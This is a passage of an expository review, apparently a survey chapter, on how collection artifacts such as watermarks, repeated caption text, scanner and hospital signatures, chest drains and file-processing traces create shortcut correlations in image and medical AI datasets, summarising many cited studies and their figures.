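In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied how owners of web images signal whether others may use them. They took a random sample of 955 images from CommonPool, a lightly filtered collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. They found watermarks on 106 of them (11%), which suggests an estimated 9% to 13% for the whole collection. They also found watermarks on 176 of 1,308 images (13%) from LAION-5B, the larger collection that includes LAION-2B.

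These figures do not show whether the marks correlate with any label. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the rates across subjects or sources. With billions of images, that requires automatic detection, which does not yet work well.

One detector found 96% of the watermarks in a standard test set, and 97% of the images it flagged had one. On the CommonPool sample, those figures fell to 52% and 43%. Part of the drop from 97% to 43% occurred because watermarks are rarer in the web images, appearing on 11% of them compared with half of the standard set. But at the detector's earlier error rates, about 83% of its flags would still have been correct. Lee and colleagues found that such detectors tend to mistake any writing in a picture for a watermark.

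LAION-5B includes a watermark score for each image, but the score is unreliable. At the usual cut-off, it caught 51% of the watermarked images in the sample, and only 34% of the images it flagged had a watermark. A developer who dropped every flagged image would keep about half the watermarked images and discard roughly two unmarked images for each watermarked one. If many of those unmarked images contain ordinary writing, the filter would also make writing rarer in the dataset.

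Searching for copyright notices doesn't solve the problem either. In the smallest English subset of CommonPool, software found a notice in the visible text of just 0.09% of the images. Another 2.27% had an entry in the copyright field of the file's metadata, which a model given only pixels never receives.

Images from one website tend to have the same mark, so it would help to know which site each image came from. But CommonPool and LAION list the address of the image file, not the page where it appeared. Of the samples from the 50 domains that supply the most images in that subset, 46% come from content delivery networks and hosting services, which store files for many unrelated sites. Lee and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to check a site's terms of use. It also makes it hard to group images by source, which any test for source-related artifacts requires.

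### Captions that repeat the words in a picture

Writing in an image can also affect whether the image enters a dataset. Most captions in collections such as LAION are short descriptions that websites attach to images in their code. A bookshop usually describes a picture of a book by its title, which is also printed on the cover. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) call descriptions that repeat words visible in the image "parrot captions".

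LAION-2B includes only image-caption pairs with a CLIP score of at least 0.28. CLIP can recognise some written text, so it can match a book's title in the caption to the title on the cover without recognising anything else in the picture. The filter therefore favours images whose text appears in the caption over images without text, such as a photograph of a garden, even when the captions are equally accurate.

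Lin and colleagues ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion LAION-2B images. It found text in 54.6% of them, and in 33.4% at least one word also appeared in the caption. Overall, 15.4% of the words in captions were visible in the image, or 30.5% counting words with small spelling differences.

They then tested how much the text contributed to the CLIP score. Images with text had an average score of 0.336, which fell to 0.297 after the researchers erased the text and filled the gap from the surrounding pixels. Erasing text can also damage the rest of the picture, so as a control they erased areas in the shape of other images' text, which lowered the score only to 0.326. Without text, the average score was still above the 0.28 threshold, but by a much smaller margin, so many individual images probably would have fallen below it.

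All these images had already passed the filter, so the experiment didn't measure what share of the dropped images had text. CC12M, an image-caption collection whose creators selected pairs by written rules instead of CLIP scores, provides a rough comparison. In CC12M, 37.1% of images contain text and 6.2% of caption words are visible in the image, both well below the figures for LAION-2B. The two collections also differ in other ways, so the CLIP filter may not explain the entire gap.

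A hand check of LAION gives a similar picture. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 pairs by what the image and caption had in common:

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The picture, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
| Only the text in the image | 20.7% |
| Both the picture and the text | 19.1% |
| The picture, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
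| Nothing | 3.7% |

Website names belong mostly in the fourth row, where watermarks and parrot captions differ. Text unrelated to the caption can lower a CLIP score, and Lin and colleagues give a watermark as one example, so the filter may be less likely to keep many watermarked pictures. But a site that prints its name on every picture and puts it in every caption could get more of its pictures through the filter, whatever they show. LAION-5B's slightly higher watermark rate (13% against CommonPool's 11%) would be consistent with this, although the samples are too small to rule out chance.

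### What training on text-heavy pairs does

Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on different selections of 3 million LAION-2B pairs to test whether parrot captions affect what a model learns. The table shows how accurately the ResNet-50 versions classified ImageNet pictures.

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% |
| No text in the images | 22.8% |
| Text in every image | 7.1% |
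| Text in every image, but none of it in the caption | 19.3% |
| Text in every image, and every caption word visible | 1.2% |

The fourth row is the most informative. Text in the image does little harm if the caption doesn't repeat it, since the model still has to use the rest of the picture to find a match. When the caption does repeat it, the model can find the match by reading the text alone. The last row probably exaggerates the effect, because captions whose words all appear in the image tend to be short and so contain less information.

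Raising the CLIP threshold can make this worse. Maini and colleagues trained models on a pool of 64 million LAION pairs. A ResNet-50 version reached 26.3% accuracy on ImageNet with the whole pool and 25.7% with only the half that had the highest CLIP scores. When they covered the text in each image before scoring and kept the top half, accuracy rose to 32.5%. The training images still had their text, so the improvement came entirely from which pairs they kept.

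The filter isn't the only cause, because models also learn to match captions to printed text from unfiltered web data. Lin and colleagues also measured how strongly models match a caption to a blank image with the same word printed on it. OpenAI's original CLIP scored 0.317, and a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered web pairs scored 0.338. A CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, which was filtered with OpenAI's model, scored 0.368, so filtering with one model also seems to pass its bias toward text on to the next.

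Whether this is a defect depends on the model's purpose. The title on a book cover is part of the thing photographed, so it is not an artifact the way a website's name is. When Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another model that links images and text, only on images containing writing, it answered 19.1% of questions about writing in pictures correctly, compared with 15.4% after training on a random selection, but it was worse at matching ordinary photographs to their captions. A developer who wants a model to read signs or documents should keep some of these pairs, but cannot control how many with a CLIP score alone.

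### Newer models

All the models in the original carton test date from 2022 or earlier. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adapted ImageNet-W for the CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 model families to compare methods for removing a concept from a model's internal representation of an image. That is a different question from whether a watermark makes a model classify an image as a carton. Nobody appears to have published results of the original test for more recent models, so how much they rely on the watermark is unknown.

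Other work suggests that models trained on web images still associate categories with graphic elements. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) found in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* that red-and-white designs push models towards "Japan" and medical symbols push them towards "senior". They attribute this to the large amount of branding in web data. Some of these associations also exist outside the data; Japan's flag, for example, is red and white.

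In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) look for associations without specifying them in advance. They have one model caption a set of images and another extract the objects and attributes mentioned. They then compare how often each attribute appears in the full set and among the images that the model under test ranks highest for a query. When the model AIMv2 ranked images for the query "person", smiling faces were 12.3 percentage points more common among the top images than in the full set.

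In another experiment, they took a set of pictures of televisions, turned half of them grey, and used a CLIP model to search for "expensive" ones. None of the top 20 was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries. This change in image processing affected the ranking, although the televisions were the same.

The paper reports no result for watermarks or logos. Parent and colleagues prove that their method can be expected to get the direction of an association right if the captioning model detects the attribute better than chance. A captioning model that describes the television but never mentions the shop's name across it fails that condition, so the method would find nothing even if the name strongly affected the ranking.

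## Scanners, markers and devices in medical images

Medical staff often decide how to image a patient based on how ill the patient seems, which links the way the image is taken to the diagnosis. Patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department get their X-rays in bed, from a portable machine. A dermatologist may circle a suspicious mole in ink or lay a ruler beside it. Tubes, drains or metal plates from earlier treatment may show up in a patient's next image.

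Hospitals differ in both equipment and disease rates, so pooling their images can create a correlation between equipment and disease labels, as in the two-source example.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), and kept X-rays from Indiana University for testing. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of the 42,396 Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the 112,120 from NIH and 1.0% of the 3,807 from Indiana.

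A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The pooled score is higher because recognising the hospital helps only when images from both are mixed. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. The formula for two sources also gives about 0.86, because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, a gap of 0.71.

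A separate network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but covering the token would not have hidden the source. When Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of almost 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest that differences in image processing or compression may be responsible.

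To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, they built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
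| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the two hospitals differed, the better the network appeared in ordinary testing and the worse it did in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column have wide margins of error, but the rise in the previous column is clear.

Pooling clearly made the network's own test score a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere, but it did not necessarily make the network worse at a new hospital. In the original data, the network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.815 at Indiana, compared with 0.725 for one trained only on NIH images and 0.756 for one trained only on Mount Sinai's. With 39 cases, those differences could be due to chance.

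Part of the difference in pneumonia rates came from the collection process. About 80% of the Mount Sinai X-rays with a recorded type were portable scans, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The software that processed Mount Sinai's radiology reports also labelled an image as pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two collections used.

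Using images from a single hospital doesn't remove such differences. At Mount Sinai, the wards used portable Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images had inverted colours and distinctive text. A network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), but so few images came from the emergency department that the department alone would predict pneumonia with an AUC of only about 0.51.

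### Hip fractures and hospital routine

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) looked at how much else a network could learn from an X-ray. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals, 3% of which showed a fracture. They used the images to predict fracture, five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 facts about hospital routine, such as the department and the day of the week.

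All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, compared with 0.78 for fracture. The facts about hospital routine alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve it.

The researchers couldn't remove the scanner's effects from an image, so they changed the test set. They kept all 207 test images with fractures and paired each with the fracture-free image whose record was most similar. When both groups have the same mix of ages or scanners, a model can't score better by recognising age or scanner.

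| What the two groups had in common | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient facts | 0.67 |
| Patient facts and hospital routine | 0.52 |

With everything balanced, the model did no better than guessing. Balancing only age and sex, the variables researchers most often have, would have revealed almost no problem. Patient differences alone don't explain the drop to 0.67, because balancing symptoms also evened out the fracture rates on the two main scanners.

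The model was weak, so its result is limited evidence about better models. Only 572 of its training images showed fractures, and the images were shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced its output to ten numbers that captured the main ways the X-rays differed. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. A thin crack in a bone would probably have little effect on them, so the classifier had little information except about the hospital's routine.

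They ran the same check on an earlier hip fracture model trained by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both the random and the fully balanced test sets. The model first located the hip joint and cropped the image around it, which removed the edges where markers tend to appear, and it kept the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It also had twice as many training images, 12% of them with fractures. The Adelaide data included fewer variables to balance, so the check was less demanding, but the result suggests that a model can learn the fracture itself when the training data and resolution allow it.

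### Ink on the skin and drains in the chest

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested how gentian violet, a purple ink surgeons use to mark skin, affected a melanoma-detecting network already approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the ink raised the network's melanoma scores for harmless moles, which led to significantly more false alarms.

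The likely reason is that doctors mark the moles that worry them, so ink was more common around melanomas in the training images. This link depends on which moles a dataset includes. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a dataset that kept images with surgical markings. Every lesion in it needed removal and none was benign, so ink could not separate melanomas from harmless moles. But the paper acknowledges that doctors might outline thick melanomas more often than thin ones, which would again link ink to the label.

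Treatment leaves larger traces in an image. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them.

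The network's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Untreated cases are the life-threatening ones, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues had warned that a network that relies on drains might miss a pneumothorax in a patient who has just arrived in an emergency department and doesn't have a drain yet.

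The gap alone doesn't prove that the network used the drain, because cases with and without drains may differ in other ways. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence, reporting that models gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains, in both men and women, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

The drain is inside the patient, but it counts as a collection artifact because its correlation with pneumothorax depends on when the images were taken. A collector who used only each patient's first X-ray, before treatment, would get pneumothoraces without drains. Testing at another hospital exposed the pneumonia network's problem, but it could easily miss this one because most hospital archives mix images from before and after treatment.

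Other devices may have the same effect. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point to breathing tubes in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from intensive care in Boston, and to pacemakers in CheXpert, from Stanford. They trained seven types of network on each of four public collections and tested them on the others. One network, trained on the Spanish collection PadChest, had an AUC of 0.944 on PadChest, 0.814 on the NIH images, 0.646 on CheXpert and 0.578 on MIMIC-CXR.

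We can't attribute all of that drop to devices or scanners, because the collections also differ in their patients and in how software labelled the images. The type of network also made a large difference, as two networks trained on the same MIMIC-CXR images scored 0.860 and 0.485 on PadChest.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories colour with two stains, hematoxylin and eosin. The colours in the digital image vary with the stain recipe, the staining time and the scanner. Researchers train many pathology models on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of more than 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals and tissue suppliers.

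In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which institution had submitted a slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six types of cancer. Patients also differ between institutions, but a model given only clinical facts such as age, ancestry and tumour stage had an average AUC of 0.623. Most of the institutional signature must therefore come from how the slides look.

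The AUC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer after colour standardisation, whichever method was used. Howard and colleagues also took slides from a single institution and added an artificial staining difference to some of them. A network identified the altered slides perfectly, and its AUC was still at least 0.934 after colour standardisation, including conversion to grey.

They then measured how much the signature helped models predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours. They tested each model twice, once with a random split and once with training and test data from different institutions. The models could predict 56 of the characteristics with the random split, but they could no longer predict 20 of those when the institutions were separate.

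| Characteristic | Cancer | AUC, random split | AUC, institutions separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Lung (squamous) | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA gene mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Three years without progression | Lung (squamous) | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous tumour type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

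Predictions of tumour grade and of hormone receptors in breast cancer barely changed. These have a clear basis in the tissue, so the models could use tissue features instead of the signature. Some mutations also remained detectable, including BRAF in colorectal cancer. For rare mutations, part of the drop may be due to chance. Separating the institutions can also hide a real biological association that exists at only one of them.

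The ancestry result shows how this can affect individual patients. The University of Chicago was the only institution whose breast cancer slides came mostly from patients of African ancestry. Models trained on other Chicago slides were more likely to predict African ancestry for Chicago patients of European ancestry, although the comparison included only three such patients.

A network can pick up these signatures without being trained to. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) compared two networks with the same design on 8,579 TCGA slides from 141 institutions. DenseNet was trained only on everyday photographs, while KimiaNet was trained further on TCGA slides to recognize cancer types. The researchers left both networks unchanged and trained a small classifier on their output to identify the institution each slide came from. Among the 24 largest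 contributors, the classifier was right 70% of the time with DenseNet's output and 86% with KimiaNet's.

They conclude that KimiaNet had learned to use institutions as a shortcut to cancer types. The dataset made that possible, because 57 institutions supplied slides of only one cancer type. Some COVID-19 X-ray datasets similarly took each diagnosis from a different source. KimiaNet's advantage in identifying institutions also persisted within single cancer types, by 14 percentage points on average. But training on slides probably makes a network better at capturing everything about a slide, including its stain. The higher accuracy shows that KimiaNet's output contains more information about the institution, but not how much of that information it used to identify cancers.

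### Pathology foundation models

Much recent work in pathology starts from a foundation model, a large network trained on many slides, usually without labels. Developers feed its output into a small classifier for each task. If the output represents the hospital more strongly than the disease, every classifier built on it starts with that weakness.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small squares of TCGA slides, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each square, they found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly, then calculated a robustness index:

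robustness index = number of neighbours with the same cancer type / number of neighbours from the same centre

On this dataset, a model that grouped squares perfectly by cancer type, regardless of centre, would score about 4, because a quarter of the neighbours would come from the same centre by chance. The best model, Virchow2, scored 1.2, and all the others scored below 1. Virchow2 and UNI2-h improved on their predecessors, but Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the original Phikon's 0.84. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's output correctly identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83%.

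De Jong and colleagues also showed that the centre contributed to wrong diagnoses. They used a classifier that gives each square the most common cancer type among its neighbours, and examined the neighbours that led to its mistakes. If the centre had no influence, 20% of these misleading neighbours would have come from the same centre as the square. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. Squares from the same slide share a centre and a cancer type, which could inflate the other results but not this one, because misleading neighbours have a different cancer type and so must come from a different slide.

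Later tests gave similar results. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) measured how tightly slides from each centre cluster together in a model's output, and its results correlated with the robustness index. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a larger comparison by Kömen and colleagues, in which none of 20 models was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to do better (correlation 0.692). Even correcting both the stain colours and the models' output did not eliminate the differences in performance between centres. Work on the problem was continuing in July 2026, when *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrained ten models to reduce it, using a benchmark with slides from 34 centres.

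### Visual cues in medical exam questions

General AI models that accept both text and images often take medical exams as a test of their skill. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, searched six collections of multiple-choice questions for anything that might give away the answer. In 13,940 images, they counted:

| Possible cue | Number found |
|---|---|
| Remaining text | 5,645 |
| Arrows, circles and other added marks | 4,970 |
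| Visible facts about the patient or setting | 2,642 |
| Devices and treatment materials | 955 |

Researchers examined 1,347 questions with possible device cues and confirmed only nine as shortcuts, with another 48 judged borderline. Text in the image revealed the answer or strongly narrowed it down in 65 questions.

They also edited 200 images to remove arrows and similar marks. Accuracy fell by 3.75 percentage points for one version of Qwen3.5 and 3.55 points for GPT-5.4-mini. Some other models' explanations often mentioned the marks, but those models lost little accuracy without them. The fact that a cue appears in a model's explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on it.

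The wording of the questions mattered much more. Thirteen model configurations averaged 62.63% accuracy with the full question and 53.96% without the image. Wang and colleagues therefore assembled 1,000 questions that are harder to answer from text alone. They repaired some questions and excluded those with confirmed device shortcuts, because erasing a tube could change the medical content. Accuracy without the image fell to 5.21% on this set. Guessing would get 20% on one of the source datasets, so the selection probably also removed questions that models could answer from ordinary medical knowledge.

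### When a clinical cue is legitimate

Doctors interpret images better when they know the patient's history. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a system making decisions entirely on its own can also benefit from facts about the patient and the hospital's routine, and that it doesn't matter whether anyone knows it uses them. That seems too permissive for facts such as which scanner was used, because the hospital may replace the scanner or send urgent patients to a different one, and the model's accuracy could then drop without warning.

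If a model's score already reflects the patient's age and recent fall, a radiologist who considers those facts alongside the score will count them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining an image model's score with the patient facts as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss is small, but AUC measures only how well the scores rank patients. Double counting can also make the estimated risk too extreme, which matters to someone deciding whether to order another scan.

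Timing also matters. Clinicians insert a chest drain after they have found a pneumothorax, so a model that relies on the drain can't help them find one. Ink around a mole appears before the diagnosis and reflects a dermatologist's suspicion, which is real evidence, but a model that relies on the ink repeats the dermatologist's opinion instead of providing an independent one. Similarly, the use of a portable X-ray machine indicates a very sick patient in most hospitals, so a model that relies on it may work well at other hospitals, but Zech and colleagues doubt that it would be of much use in practice.

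Whether a cue is legitimate also depends on the question. Wang and colleagues point out that a chest tube may be the subject of an exam question, and that an arrow may be needed to show which structure the question is about. MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays, has only the labels "normal" and "abnormal", and metal hardware counts as abnormal, so a network that looks for metal is using a legitimate cue. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the network's AUC was 0.98 for images with hardware and only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Even a legitimate cue can therefore make the average of 0.91 misleading for a clinic that wants to detect worn joints.

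## Combining sources that each supply one class

Some datasets take all their positives from one source and all their negatives from another, often because no available source has both. The first factor in the formula for two sources is then exactly 1, and a model can get every label right by recognising the source. In the pneumonia study, by contrast, each hospital supplied both positives and negatives, although their disease rates were very different.

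Such a dataset also rules out the check that exposed the marker in the two-source example, because no source has both positives and negatives to compare. The risk therefore depends on how easily a model can identify an item's source.

### Naming the dataset

Researchers usually use a dataset-origin test to check whether image datasets can be told apart. They train a classifier to name the dataset an image came from, then test it on new images from the same datasets. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained classifiers on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets. The best one, a simple linear classifier, was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

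Subject matter was part of the reason, since some collections had more city streets and others more countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cars cropped out of five of the datasets, and accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars still differed between datasets, with Caltech-101 mostly showing them from the side and ImageNet including many racing cars. A classifier can use choices like these as well as artifacts to identify an image's origin, so high accuracy doesn't show which it used.

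They also tested the effect of changing the negatives. They trained car and person detectors on six datasets, then tested each detector on positives from its own dataset and negatives from all six. Performance fell by about 20% on three of the datasets, apparently because the detectors mistook some of the unfamiliar negatives for cars or people. A detector learns to separate its positives from the particular negatives it has seen, which may be much easier than recognising a car.

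Thirteen years later, Liu and He ran the origin test on much larger and more varied collections (*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, 2024). Their main test used a million training images from each of three datasets: YFCC (100 million Flickr images), CC12M and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl).

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, a network with 27 million parameters | 84.7% |
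| The same network, with blurred images | 78.1% |
| The same network, with noise added to the images | 75.1% |
| The same network, with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels | 68.4% |
| A version with 7,000 parameters | 72.4% |
| 20 machine-learning researchers, on average | 45.4% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

If each of these collections supplied one class of a new dataset, a network could label about 85% of new images correctly from their origin alone. People were much worse at identifying an image's origin, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples, so a developer who looks through a pooled dataset may not notice the problem.

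As a control, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three sets. A network trained on 10,000 images from each set could memorise which set each image came from, but it did no better than guessing on new images. The high scores on the real datasets must therefore come from differences between those datasets.

Liu and He also tested all 20 combinations of three datasets from a group of six. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them and ranged from 62.8% to 72.1% in the other four, which are the only combinations that include both DataComp and LAION. Both collections come from Common Crawl, so a shared source probably makes datasets harder to tell apart. The section on web pages covers origin tests on text datasets.

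### Subject matter or file history

Because the network still did well on blurred and noisy images, Liu and He concluded that it used more than low-level traces such as compression. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, arguing that a network with 7,000 parameters would be unlikely to beat experts by 27 percentage points if the task required understanding what the pictures show.

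Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute networks' ability to name the dataset an image came from to image size. The collections have different typical resolutions, but developers scale all images to one size before training. The scaling software calculates each new pixel from several old ones, which leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size. When Saleknia and Sabokrou replaced the photographs with computer-generated patterns that had no subject, networks could still name the dataset. They argue that noise and colour changes do not remove these traces.

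They then tried to measure differences in subject matter alone. They used DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, to represent each image as a list of numbers, then clustered the images into as many groups as there were datasets. The groups matched the datasets little better than chance.

The pattern experiment is good evidence that image size alone can identify a dataset. The grouping experiment is weaker evidence that the datasets have similar subject matter. Suppose 60% of one dataset's photographs are outdoors and 40% of another's, and the algorithm sorts the images into outdoor and indoor groups. The groups would match the datasets only 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, despite the large difference in subject matter. A trained classifier could combine many such differences to tell the datasets apart.

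YFCC, CC12M and DataComp also differ in subject matter. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports that YFCC has many outdoor scenes and pictures of people together, as one might expect from Flickr. DataComp has the fewest distinct objects per image, possibly because its creators kept images that resembled ImageNet's. DataComp and CC12M contain more advertisements and other graphics than YFCC.

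The distinction matters mainly when repairing a dataset, because a developer can choose images of similar original size but can't easily remove differences that come from the habits of Flickr users and advertisers.

### What image encoders retain

Many image classifiers build on a general-purpose encoder such as CLIP, just as the pathology classifiers build on a foundation model. If the encoder discarded all traces of file history, the classifier could not use them.

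In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders and found that many retain traces of how an image was processed. They processed ImageNet pictures with six levels of JPEG compression, three amounts of sharpening, three amounts of resizing and four resizing methods, then trained a linear classifier to identify each setting from the encoder's output. For some encoders trained on captioned images, the classifier identified the level of compression and the amounts of sharpening and resizing more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% by chance for compression and 33% for the other two. The resizing method was harder to identify, and encoders trained without labels or captions generally retained the least information about processing.

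Photographs also carry traces of the camera that took them. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with camera details and covered 95% of each picture so that its subject would reveal little about the camera. No photographer appeared in both the training and test sets. With every encoder trained on captions, a classifier could still identify the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and with some encoders more than 30%. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

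To test whether compression traces affect recognition, researchers classified each test picture using the labelled pictures that the encoder represented most similarly. Accuracy was only slightly lower when they assigned compression settings at random than when all pictures had the same setting. But when the test picture shared its setting only with its own category, or only with the other categories, accuracy changed considerably for some encoders. Mixed compression therefore does little harm unless it correlates with the label, as it would if each source supplied one class.

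They found a similar effect with cameras, using 730 scenes photographed with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the task was to find the other photograph of the same scene. One encoder found it almost every time when the rest of the collection came from the other type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when the rest came from the same type as the given photograph.

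### Stronger and weaker correlations in training data

An encoder might retain these traces simply because they are in the pixels, or because they helped it during training. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation by varying how strongly file history correlated with the subject of the training images. They measured the correlation with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when they correspond perfectly.

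In the 1,000-category ImageNet, V between compression settings and category labels is only 0.047. Stojnić and colleagues assigned each category one of 22 compression settings and made new versions of the dataset. In each version, they compressed a fixed share of the images with their category's setting and the rest with a random one. V was roughly equal to that share.

As the correlation between compression and label rose, the networks retained more information about compression and relied on it more when recognising objects. Their accuracy fell on the ordinary test images, most clearly at high correlations, but rose when the researchers compressed the test images in the same way as the training images. The photographs and labels were the same throughout, so the correlation itself must have caused both changes.

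Networks trained on the strongly correlated versions also retained more information about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the researchers had not changed. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, information about compression peaked in the middle layers and then declined, but in one trained with a strong correlation it kept increasing. Networks seem to learn to ignore file history when it does little to help predict the labels.

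The correlations in web data are stronger. About 40 million images in a cleaned version of LAION-2B still have camera details, which Stojnić and colleagues compared with 6,238 topics derived from the captions. For example, images with captions about football had longer focal lengths than images of plots of land. They then trained encoders on three subsets of 6.4 million images:

- The "stronger" subset, with a V of 0.396, kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera manufacturer and settings.
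- The "baseline" subset, with a V of 0.255, was a random sample.
- The "weaker" subset, with a V of 0.166, had topics spread evenly within each combination.

Camera differences disturbed recognition most in encoders trained on the stronger subset and tended to disturb it least in those trained on the weaker one, which were also the best at recognising objects. These results agree with the compression experiment but are less conclusive because the subsets contain different images. Keeping only the most common topics also makes a dataset less varied, which could reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to cameras. There was no clear pattern in how well a classifier could recover camera details from the encoders.

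### COVID-19 X-rays

Some of the best-known large archives of chest X-rays predate COVID-19. According to Rafferty and Rajan, CheXpert and PadChest end in 2017 and MIMIC-CXR in 2016. Anyone who used them to train a COVID-19 detector had to get positive cases from another source.

A neural network can easily recognise such archives. Rafferty and Rajan trained one to identify whether an X-ray came from one of these three or from the NIH collection, using only images taken from the same angle. Its overall F1 score, which combines the share of each source's images it found with how often its identifications were correct, was 0.993 out of 1. The network could have used text in the images or differences in scanners or image processing.

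In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined COVID-19 detectors trained on pooled collections. The detectors appeared accurate on held-out images from the same sources but failed at new hospitals. Explanation tools showed that the detectors relied on features unrelated to the disease, including left-right markers like those in the pneumonia study. The researchers warned that testing at another hospital is not enough, because some shortcuts work there too.

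### Brain scans without tumours

The most widely used public dataset for classifying brain tumours in MRI scans combines three older collections. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, report that the dataset's tumour-free scans come from one collection and its tumour scans from the others. To measure how much a scan's source reveals about its label, they trained a classifier on file properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, without access to the scan itself.

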